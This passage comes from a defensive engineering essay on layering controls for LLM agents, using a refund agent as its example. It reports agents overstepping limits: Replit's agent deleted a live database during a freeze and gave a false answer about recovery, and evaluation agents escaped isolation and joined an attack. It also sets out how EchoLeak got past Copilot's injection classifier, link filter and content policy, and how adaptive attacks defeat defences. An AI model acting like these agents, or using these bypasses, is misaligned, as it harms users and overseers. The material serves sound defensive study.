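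News coverage dwelt on the agent's statement that it had panicked, which is weak evidence about the cause. A language model asked to explain a mistake will generate a plausible explanation, and a log of the commands it ran is far more reliable. The false answer about recovery matters more to a designer, because Lemkin was relying on the component that had caused the damage for information about it. If the refund agent pays the wrong people, the shop should use the payment provider's records to find out how much money has gone.

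Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several fixes within days. The main one, first released as a beta, gave each application separate development and production databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning mode, in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but pointed out that it doesn't enforce a freeze.

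Replit has since taken the repair further by replacing the instruction with enforcement outside the agent. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy.

The agent still has one route to the live data. It can delete a table or column in the development database, and publishing the application applies that change to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the application on a migrated copy, and waits for the user's approval. A user who approves without reading could still lose a table, so a separate backup is worth having.

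Replit took longer to close the other routes than the announcement suggested. Under its older system, copying an application also copied the address of its database, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. The protection also covers only databases that Replit manages. A team that keeps live data with another provider and stores a password for it in the project has to limit what that password permits.

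Another layer of control would have helped in July 2025. A database credential without permission to delete records would have prevented the loss, and a backup outside the agent's reach would have made it temporary, roughly as the rollback did.

Similarly, a shop that suspects fraud might add "issue no refunds today" to the refund agent's system prompt. A real freeze would be an employee-controlled switch in the refund service that makes the service reject every request.

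Nobody attacked Lemkin's agent, and two much larger disclosures in 2026 also concern agents that got past restrictions while doing their assigned work. In July 2026, about 1,200 evaluation agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions on data and web access, with minimal real-world impact.

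### EchoLeak and the three controls in Copilot

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question about work, the software retrieves relevant emails and files and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer. Copilot can read whatever the employee can read, and anyone can email the employee, so text written by an outsider can end up in the prompt.

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could use such an email to obtain confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. It is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open a link or an attachment. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but people who use Copilot ask it questions all day.

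*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three controls that Microsoft had in place between the outsider's email and the outsider's server.

| Control | What it examined | What it took for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A classifier for prompt injection | The wording of incoming text | Malicious instructions read differently from ordinary business requests |
| A filter on Copilot's answers | Links to outside addresses | The filter recognises every way of writing a link that the chat window can display |
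| A content security policy, which limits the addresses a web page may load things from | The address that the browser contacts directly | An approved address will not fetch material from an unapproved one |

Each of the three controls had a gap. The classifier missed instructions phrased as a normal request to a colleague. The filter removed links written in one notation but not another. The content security policy blocked unknown addresses, but its list of approved ones included a Microsoft service that would contact other addresses on request. Private data could therefore be sent out in the address of an image, which the chat window loaded automatically.

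Each of the three controls needed its own bypass, but they shared a weakness. Each checked only how text looked at one point in the process, and the email's sender could influence that text. None of them kept track of the fact that a stranger's email and the company's private files had gone into the same prompt. A fourth filter of the same type would have required one more bypass, and attackers can take their time finding one.

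No customer is known to have been harmed. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence of malicious use, and the demonstrated theft took place in controlled research. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high).

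Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from a production AI system. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about such flaws, saw it as a longer variant of an attack already found in a dozen products. He attributes the danger to what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The refund agent has all three because it looks up orders, reads strangers' emails and writes replies.

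Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. It began the repair in April 2025 and deployed the full fix in May, four months after the report. Public disclosure followed on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

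Stripping the overlooked notation closes a known gap, but the filter still has to recognise every other notation. Limiting where data can go, or which data can appear together in one prompt, doesn't depend on recognising notations. Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against each part of the attack. They expect human approval, lists of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy and a tightly controlled image proxy to stop the automatic leak, but think that marking external text as untrusted inside the prompt would not.

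These ratings are informed guesses, because Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and neither reproduced the attack nor tested the defences. Much also depends on what "strict" means, because Copilot already had a content security policy. To be strict enough, the policy would have to exclude any service that forwards requests to arbitrary addresses, or Microsoft would have to restrict where that service can connect.

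The paper's ratings also seem to contradict its text on one important defence. According to the text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. In the ratings, however, limiting Copilot to internal sources by default does not stop the automatic leak. This may be because users can override a default. If an employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, the stranger's text enters the prompt again, and unless the software then keeps internal files out, the prompt will contain the same dangerous mix of untrusted text and internal data.

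Separating outside emails from the company's own material would therefore have worked, provided that ordinary software enforced the separation on every request. It would also have made Copilot less useful, because an employee preparing for a meeting with a supplier wants an answer that draws on both the supplier's emails and the company's own notes.

A related flaw shows why it matters where outgoing requests are checked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which a malicious email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send out data from a connected Gmail inbox. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so a policy in the user's browser could not block it, and monitoring software on the user's computer could miss the leak.

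### OpenHarness and the folder that the rules did not match

OpenHarness is an open-source agent harness, the software that runs a model's tool calls. Its tools include one that searches for text inside files and another that finds files by name. Users can write rules that bar the agent from parts of the disk, and a permission checker compares each request with those rules.

In this case ordinary code made the decision, but it contained a mistake, which NVD's *CVE-2026-40515 Detail*, published in April 2026, attributes to incomplete path normalisation. The checker did not properly compare a search's starting directory with the configured rules, so the search could enter a forbidden area.

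Path normalisation, which converts every file name to one standard form before comparing it with anything, is necessary because one file can have many names. A program can refer to a file by its full location, by directions from the current folder, or through a shortcut stored somewhere else, and the operating system resolves all of these to the same file. A checker that compares only spelling can fail to match a request to a rule that covers the same file.

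According to NVD's entry, the search tools could have disclosed configuration files, directory contents and secret keys that give access to other systems. The entry does not report an actual theft. The security company VulnCheck scored the flaw 8.7 out of 10. It rated the effect on confidentiality as high and found no effect on data integrity, because the searches could read files but not change them. Reading alone can be serious, since someone who obtains a payment key can spend money without using the agent again.

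The developers corrected the checker, but until users installed the new version, operating system permissions could have added another layer of protection. If the agent runs under an account that has no permission to open the key files, a search fails however the request spells their location, because the operating system applies permissions to the file it actually finds. Keeping the keys on a different machine would also work. The same remedy applies to the file writes that Li and colleagues got through the shell, although those requests never reached the check, whereas in OpenHarness the check ran and returned the wrong result.

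Incorrect authorisation checks are common enough to have their own entry, CWE-863, in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. GCVE's *CWE-863*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 6,891 vulnerabilities of this type, most of them in products unrelated to AI.

AxonFlow is a platform that applies written policies to AI systems. Its developers reviewed their own code in April 2026 and published an advisory in May covering eight fixes. In one fault, an organisation's identifier in the body of a request could override the identity verified at login, so the platform could judge one customer's request under another customer's policies. In another, the check failed open, granting permissive read access to requests that lacked the customer's identifying information instead of refusing them.

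AxonFlow's hosted trial service also had a rule against SQL injection that only warned by default, so requests that looked like attacks triggered the rule and still went through. A shop that buys a policy engine for its refund agent should therefore check that each rule exists and blocks requests. It should also test what happens when a field is missing, or when the identity in the model's tool call differs from the one in the login session.

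### What public cases cannot show

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a particular control is sufficient, but these four cases don't show how often each control fails. Estimating that would require knowing how many attempts each control stopped, and organisations rarely publish such figures. A routine success, such as the shop's refund service rejecting a $900 request, would go unreported.

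Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a partial exception. The company searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for signs that a model had escaped its sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. In evaluations that ran in the company's own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these compromised an outside system. This is useful evidence that the sandbox boundary held, although it comes from the company that built the sandbox.

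The number of known failures also depends on how thoroughly people search for them, and an operator that keeps no transcripts could have several incidents and report none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations that a partner had mistakenly connected to the open internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a further set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

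Publicity also distorts the sample. The Replit deletion became known because the customer had a large audience and posted about it as it happened, and security researchers have good reasons to examine Microsoft's products before a small company's. These cases therefore do not show that large vendors build worse controls, or that coding agents fail more often than agents that handle refunds.

The claims about which additional layer would have stopped each incident are similarly limited, because they are inferred from how each system worked and nobody has rerun the incidents with that layer in place. The inference is strong for a database credential that cannot delete anything, but weaker for a filter or a human approver, because either could have failed.

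### Four kinds of failure

The failures fall into four kinds, each of which needs a different repair. Wording Lemkin's freeze more emphatically would not have enforced it, and a better permission checker cannot stop a request that never reaches it. A single incident can involve several kinds of failure. In EchoLeak, the link filter parsed the answer incorrectly, the content security policy did not check the final destination, and all three controls shared a further weakness.

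| Kind of failure | Documented case | The same failure in the refund agent | What repairs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The control was advice | Replit: the freeze was an instruction to the model | The $200 limit exists only in the system prompt | Software that rejects the action whatever the model outputs |
| The control did not see the path | McDonald's: requests could reach the server without the app's check | An old script pays refunds with its own credential | A check at the point that every request must pass, and removal of other credentials |
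| The control misread the request | OpenHarness: the checker did not match a directory to the rule that covered it | The check reads "200,00" as 200 and the payment provider reads it as 20,000 | One standard form for each value, which both the check and the tool use |
| The control shared a weakness with the next layer | EchoLeak: one email could shape the text that all three controls examined | An email filter and a second model both judge the same persuasive complaint | A layer that relies on something the attacker cannot influence, such as a daily cap at the payment provider |

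## Estimating how much protection several layers give

The email in EchoLeak got past three controls in a row, so the number of controls is a poor measure of safety. Even before it builds anything, a team can calculate a rough but better measure from estimates of how often each layer fails, how often the layers fail together, and what share of actions never reach them.

### Independent layers and common causes

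Suppose the shop puts three layers between a harmful refund request and the payment, and each misses 10% of such requests. If the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the probabilities multiply. All three layers then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of harmful requests, and each further layer with the same miss rate cuts that figure by a factor of ten.

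Real layers are rarely independent. A common-cause failure is one fault or trick that defeats several layers at once, such as a bad edit to a rule file that two checks share, or a persuasive email that fools both a filter and a second model. Engineers who assess redundant safety equipment, such as backup pumps, allow for this with a correction called the beta-factor model. A simplified version gives the probability *P* that all *n* layers fail:

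*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the probability that any one layer fails, and *β* (beta) is the fraction of those failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. The term *βp* is the chance that a common cause makes all the layers fail, however many there are. The other term is the chance that every layer fails independently.

With *p* = 10% and *β* = 0.1, the common cause contributes 1% and three separate failures contribute 0.09³, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.07%, roughly ten times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently.

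| Number of layers, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, with *β* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

The last column levels off at 1% because *βp* doesn't depend on *n*, so a fourth layer would add almost no protection for the shop. Halving *β* to 0.05 would lower the figure for three layers to 0.59%, which no number of extra layers could achieve with *β* at 0.1.

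The value 0.1 is only an illustration. A team can estimate its own *β* by running the same attacks against each layer separately. Suppose an email filter misses 100 of 1,000 attack emails and a second model also misses 100. If their failures were independent, about 10 emails would get past both. If 50 do, *β* is close to one half, and adding the second model only halves the number of successful attacks.

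### Actions that never reach the layers

The formula covers only requests that the layers examine. Suppose 2% of the agent's actions take a path with no check, perhaps through a forgotten script, and every harmful action on that path succeeds. If the other 98% pass through three independent layers that together miss 0.1% of harmful actions, the overall failure rate is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Making those layers perfect would lower the rate only to 2%. Adding the existing layers to the unchecked path would lower it to 0.1%.

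Published research has gaps of this kind too. Chu placed 116 papers on a grid of seven parts of an agent and four time spans over which an attack can unfold. Seven of the 28 cells contained no defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. Chu alone sorted the papers, and companies may have defences they haven't published, so the count is approximate. Still, a company that builds its defences from published research can't assume they cover every path.

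These averages apply to accidents, such as a model misreading $38 as $380, which happen on each path roughly in proportion to how often the agent uses it. If path *i* carries a share *wᵢ* of the actions and fails with probability *fᵢ*, accidents get through at the average rate, Σ *wᵢfᵢ*. An attacker who knows the paths picks the one with the largest *fᵢ*. Once someone has found the forgotten script, the relevant failure rate is 100% rather than the 2.1% average.

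If a filter misses 10% of attack emails, an attacker can also keep rewording an email until one version gets through, then reuse that version. The arithmetic is useful for comparing designs, but it overestimates protection whenever someone is trying to make the layers fail.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually estimate *p* for a model-level defence by attacking it and recording the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. They often use AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call tools, which has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases according to Narisetty and colleagues. Each security case pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising a day's appointments, with an instruction planted in data that the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction. Researchers also record whether the agent completes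 the user's task, because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean a good defence. Narisetty and colleagues tested a small, undefended open model on part of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time in tasks using the messaging app Slack, 19% in banking tasks and never in office tasks. In one office-task transcript they examined, the model read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. For office tasks, the model could achieve only three of the six attack goals even when asked directly. A team should therefore test its agent undefended first, because a defence can't lower a rate that is already zero.

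Benchmarks also leave out some attacks. Chu found none that cover attacks spread across sessions, in which an agent stores planted text in its memory and acts on it weeks later.

The larger problem is that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed. They predate most of the defences, and a developer can tune a defence until it stops them. A fixed test therefore estimates how well a defence will do against people who reuse old attacks. Estimating how well it will do against people who study it calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

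### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence on the difference comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve model-level defences and found that most failed more than 90% of the time. The defences were of four types: special prompts, training on known attacks, classifiers that screen text, and hidden tests that an attacker supposedly can't anticipate. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks.

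For each defence, Nasr and colleagues followed the original paper's evaluation where they could and chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed. Some attacks came from automated methods that used feedback to improve their attempts, and others came from more than 500 people in an online competition. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders make mistakes that an attack can exploit.

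In fixed AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded against two prompt-based defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from 2% to 96%. They beat three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time and the most resistant, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON relied partly on attackers not knowing how it worked, but this secrecy added little protection. Attacks designed without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attacks designed with it.

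These numbers don't rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because the automated attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking classifiers could see the classifier's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the shop could not. But the human participants had limited feedback, and together they broke every scenario in a selected subset, while automated search broke 69% of them.

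The shop should therefore assume that *p* for a model-level defence is close to one against a determined attacker, even if a fixed test found a much lower value. Combining layers that fail this often adds little protection. Three independent layers that each fail 90% of the time will all fail at once about 73% of the time. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept succeeding when they combined several guardrails, although they still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

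### One attempt and a hundred attempts

An attacker who can email the shop once can usually email it again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often repeated prompt injection attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. It used attacks from a competition among expert testers. According to the model's system card (the safety report published with a model), Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

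The measured curve probably flattens because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If no attack works on half of them and each attempt on the other half succeeds 9.4% of the time, the average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 31% after ten and 50% after a hundred, which is roughly the measured pattern. A determined attacker's chance of success against the refund agent could therefore be close to 0% or close to 100%, and the shop can't tell which from a published average.

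Those figures are now out of date. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports rates of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios. The best model from another developer reached 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's safety classifiers passed 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs to an older Claude model, as they would in the real product, so the results are not all Fable 5.1's own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the card.

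Scores can go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after fifteen attempts. The Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The test conditions also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

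Scores also vary with what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in one coding environment. But when the model operated a computer through its screen, 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts without extra safeguards, and 57.1% with them.

Fixed and more adaptive tests also still give very different results. On the fixed benchmark, attackers given fifteen attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Anthropic also reports a test with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40.

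Anthropic then added probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The share of successful attempts fell from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 and its probes might have done better. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact task they target, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

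### Why model-level layers are still worth having

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. This reduction is useful even though some attacks still get through. If a thousand malicious emails produce twenty harmful refund requests instead of ninety, the outside checks have fewer chances to fail and an employee has time to investigate each request.

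Detection gives more protection if the shop acts on alerts. Suppose each attack email has a 2% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 60% chance of triggering an alert, and the shop blocks the sender at the first alert. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the block is 2 / (2 + 60), or about 3%. Without blocking, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop has to block something that costs money to replace, such as a customer account with a paid order, because anyone can open another email account.

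Models can also judge harm inside permitted actions, which fixed rules miss. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the property at stake judgment integrity. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision when a user gives it the task *q* and it reads the untrusted data *d*. Adding irrelevant material *δ* to the data should leave the decision unchanged:

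*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

In the refund agent, *q* is the shop's instruction to assess a claim, *d* is the customer's email, and *δ* might be a paragraph about how fair-minded the shop has always been. If that paragraph changes the agent's decision from a refusal to a $150 refund, the agent has still stayed within its spending limit and paid a permitted recipient. Qu and colleagues compared several published defences and found that those that restrict tool calls do not protect judgment integrity. Some detectors give partial protection by removing explicit instructions from the text.

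Plain flattery contains no instruction to remove, so the shop should also test the agent's judgment. It can give the agent pairs of emails that are identical except that one includes a flattering paragraph, and count how often the decision changes.

### The case against piling up layers

A long list of safeguards can give false assurance. Managers may grant an agent more permissions because it has six defences, without asking whether one email could defeat all six. Qu and colleagues criticise several security add-ons for OpenClaw, an open agent platform, for combining sandboxes, pattern scanners and injection filters without defining the property that the combination should guarantee. Without that definition, nobody can say what is missing.

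Each layer also adds code, settings and updates, any of which can introduce a new fault. Extra layers can block honest customers too. If five layers each wrongly refuse 2% of valid refunds, independently of one another, together they refuse 9.6%. Nasr and colleagues found that the classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and that making them strict enough to catch subtle attacks would cause significantly more.

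Layers that call a model add expense and delay to every request. Outside enforcement can also be expensive if a model writes its rules. In one small test by Narisetty and colleagues, enforcement of this kind took about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

The worst case is a second model built on the same base model as the agent, because it may make the same mistakes. Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gray Swan filled its benchmarks with attacks that worked on models from several developers, which suggests *β* can be high even between models from different companies.

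These objections are good reasons to reject many layers, but not to rely on one. Most of them barely apply to a daily limit at the payment provider, which needs no model, refuses few honest customers if the shop sets it sensibly, and has an effect that is easy to state. Every layer does add complexity, which is a reason to choose a few that fail in different ways. Anthropic's coding tool pairs the probes on incoming data with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and the company says an attack would have to defeat both independently. The two do act at different points, but having to defeat both doesn't make their failures statistically independent. Only a test that counts how often both miss the same attack could establish that.

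A sensible rule is to add a layer only if it differs from the existing ones in mechanism, position and administrator. Mechanism is what the layer bases its decision on, position is where the request meets it, and the administrator is whoever can change it or switch it off. A small set for the refund agent could look like this:

| Layer | Mechanism | Position | Administrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
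| Injection classifier | A model's judgement of the wording | Before text reaches the agent | The team that runs the agent |
| Policy check | Written rules applied to order and payment records | Between the agent and the refund service | The payments engineers |
| Daily limit | A fixed total | At the payment provider | The finance manager, through a separate login |

To apply the rule, the shop checks each pair of layers for a single event that would defeat both, such as one cleverly worded email, one bad edit or one stolen password. A second injection classifier would fail this test, because an email that fools the first may well fool the second. The policy check and the daily limit would also fail the test if the same password could change both. In that case, moving one of them to a different account would protect the shop more than adding another filter.

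## Listing every path from the model to a real effect

To decide where its layers should go, the shop needs to list every way the model's output can cause an effect. Starting from the effects is safer than starting from the agent's list of tools, because different tools can often produce the same effect.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested a defence that removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, from an office agent running on GPT-4o mini, an older small model. The measured attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. In one run, however, the agent still got the attacker's text out by adding an outside address to a calendar invitation. The benchmark checked only for emails, so it counted that run as safe. A list organised by effect would include both email and calendar invitations under "text reaches an outsider".

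### Working back from each effect

The team first lists everything the system could change or disclose, including effects nobody wants. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action that make a useful checklist. They range from reading and drafting, through contacting outsiders and moving money, to changing access rights and creating further agents. For each deployment, the team records which actions are permitted and which are prohibited. The refund agent, for example, may return money to the original card but may not pay a new recipient. The team has to search for paths to the prohibited effects too, because unintended paths are the most likely to lack a check.

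The next step is to trace each effect backwards. For payments, the payment provider can list the credentials that can be used to move money. Each credential leads to the programs that hold it, and each program leads to whatever can start it or supply its input. A branch ends when it reaches the model's output or something the model's output cannot influence.

Software can help list these paths in large programs. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes a tool that finds sensitive operations in an agent's source code, such as running a command or writing a file, and traces back from each one. In 67 agent code repositories, it found 23,866 candidates, far more than anyone would list by hand. It found a possible link from an agent-facing input for 41% of them and a possible guard for only 13%.

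These candidates still need checking, because most are not vulnerabilities. Cui checked 22 behaviours by reproducing them and found that 20 were guarded and one was a confirmed vulnerability. The tool also reads only source code, so the shop still has to ask the payment provider what a credential permits in the running system.

| Route | How the model's output becomes an effect | Question that helps to find it |
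| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared tools | The software runs the tool call | What else can each tool do, besides what the agent needs? |
| Shell, or code the model writes | The program does whatever its account allows | What can that account read, change and connect to? |
| Browser | It loads addresses and submits forms | Which sites is it logged in to? |
| Shared files | Another program opens or runs the file | Who uses that folder? |
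| Memory | A later session acts on saved text | Which sessions read it, and with which tools? |
| Other agents | They act with their own permissions | What may they do on this agent's behalf? |
| Links and images in output | A browser or mail program contacts the address | Which screens display the output, and what do they load? |
| Logs | Another system reads an entry and reacts | What can that system trigger? |

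### Who controls the text

The team notes beside each route who can put text into it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) divides tools into those that retrieve data from sources the operator controls, those that retrieve data outsiders can influence, and those that act. These categories are a useful start, but giving a whole tool one label can mislead. The shop runs its own order database, but a customer typed the delivery notes in it, so the team should label individual fields.

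Besides customers, Natanzi and Tang list suppliers, who can tamper with plug-ins and tool descriptions, and insiders with access to prompts and settings. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes paths on which one tool's output, perhaps reworded by the model, becomes another tool's input several steps later. Because the text can still do harm at that point, an entry marked "customer" stays marked after the model has summarised it.

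### Shrinking the list

Every path needs maintenance and testing, so the team should remove as many as it can before designing any checks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives two common examples of unneeded functionality. One is a plugin that developers tried out, replaced and never removed. The other is a mailbox plugin installed to summarise messages, although it can also send them.

Replacing a general tool with a narrow one usually removes the most paths. If the refund agent had `run_sql(query)`, which runs any database command the model writes, the list of effects would include everything the database account can do. With `refund_order(order_id)`, the model supplies only an order number, and the refund service finds the amount and the card in its own records. No email can change the recipient, because the call has no field for one. The narrow tool is less flexible, so refunding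 half the price would require a second narrow tool or an employee.

Separating reading from writing also helps, as long as permissions enforce the separation. Limiting `run_sql` to queries that begin with SELECT, the SQL command for reading, is not enough. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that such a query may call functions that do more than read. OWASP recommends a database account without permission to insert, update or delete.

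Reading a web page can also send data out, because the requested address can contain private text, as the image address did in EchoLeak. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under different approval rules. A rule that asked for approval before writes caught 18 of the 29 attack actions they could identify. A stricter rule, which also checked for actions that could send data out once the session had read data, caught all 29. It caught the additional 11 only because it treated web retrieval as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule increased approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904.

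### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

Two tools that are acceptable alone can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises against ever combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He notes that a single tool can supply all three, as one GitHub connector did.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

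- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Willison's rule and Meta's differ on an agent that reads public bug reports and can delete production files but cannot send anything out. Willison's rule permits it because it lacks one part of the trifecta, while Meta's does not. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) welcomes this extension, because the trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's rule is more permissive about remedies, allowing all three properties if a person or another reliable check validates the agent's actions. It also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, the agent can browse the web first, then lose all outside communication before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the untrusted text is still in the model's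 context.

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. Willison later objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", even though an agent with no private data could read a stranger's email and publish a fraudulent link on the shop's public page. Meta has since reworded the diagram, and its guidance describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule also isn't designed to prevent ordinary mistakes, such as the deletion of Lemkin's records.

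A limit on each session also misses harm that builds up across sessions or agents. In the delayed memory attacks Chu describes, the later session may appear to contain no untrusted input. Hsu and colleagues give the example of three agents, where one retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and the third submits it. The team should therefore treat everything that shares memory or passes messages as one system, and apply the rule to that system.

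The refund agent can't give up A, because its job is to read customers' emails. It can narrow B by opening only the verified customer's orders, so a reply to Alice can reveal little she doesn't already know. It also keeps C, because refunds change state. The shop relies on the provider's daily limit to cap its losses from false claims.

### Grading the effects

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how far someone can undo them.

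| Class | What recovery involves | Example in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | The software can restore the earlier state exactly | Changing an internal tag after saving the old one |
| R2, compensable | A known further step repairs it at a limited, known cost | Reserving a replacement lamp that the shop can release |
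| R3, hard to recover | A person or an outside process has to help | Refunding the wrong customer and asking for the money back |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for it | Sending Bob's address to Alice |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if the system recorded it in full, whoever is acting already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A system can offer an undo button without meeting any of these conditions. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy always erased any later edits by a colleague.

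An action's grade should depend on more than its reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi put every message to an outsider in R4, and their suggested policy never lets an agent perform R4 actions on its own. Applied strictly, that policy would stop the refund agent from telling Alice that her $38 is on its way. Waghmare and Sufi accept that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' awareness of risk, also considers the scale of an action, how vulnerable the affected people are, and how much else depends on the component the agent changes.

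The shop can combine reversibility, size and who is harmed into three grades:

- **Low:** the shop can undo the effect itself and nobody outside is affected. One check and a log are enough.
- **Medium:** the effect is hard to undo, but the loss has a ceiling and falls mainly on the shop. The path needs a policy check and a limit that somebody else administers.
- **High:** the harm falls on someone else, or has no ceiling. The team should remove the path or narrow it. If it can do neither, the path needs two layers that fail differently, and usually a person's approval.

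The grade applies to the call and its arguments, because one tool can perform both a narrow read and a bulk export. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) makes the same point about its own risk tiers. In the inventory, each path gets the grade of the worst call it still accepts. Two people should grade separately and use the higher grade until they agree. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft labels with AI assistance, the review agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the other 73 higher.

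### The refund agent's paths

The inventory below assumes the shop has found three things missing from its original list of four tools. The agent's software saves a summary of each conversation and writes notes on orders, and a voucher plugin from an old trial is still installed. The grades describe each path before the listed layers are in place.

| Path | Who can influence the text | Worst effect | Grade | Layers or repair |
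| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund tool to payment provider | Customer | False claims paid, up to the daily limit | Medium | Policy check; provider's daily limit |
| Reply tool to mail gateway | Customer | Another customer's data disclosed | High | Recipient set by software; only the verified customer's orders open; gateway blocks other customers' details |
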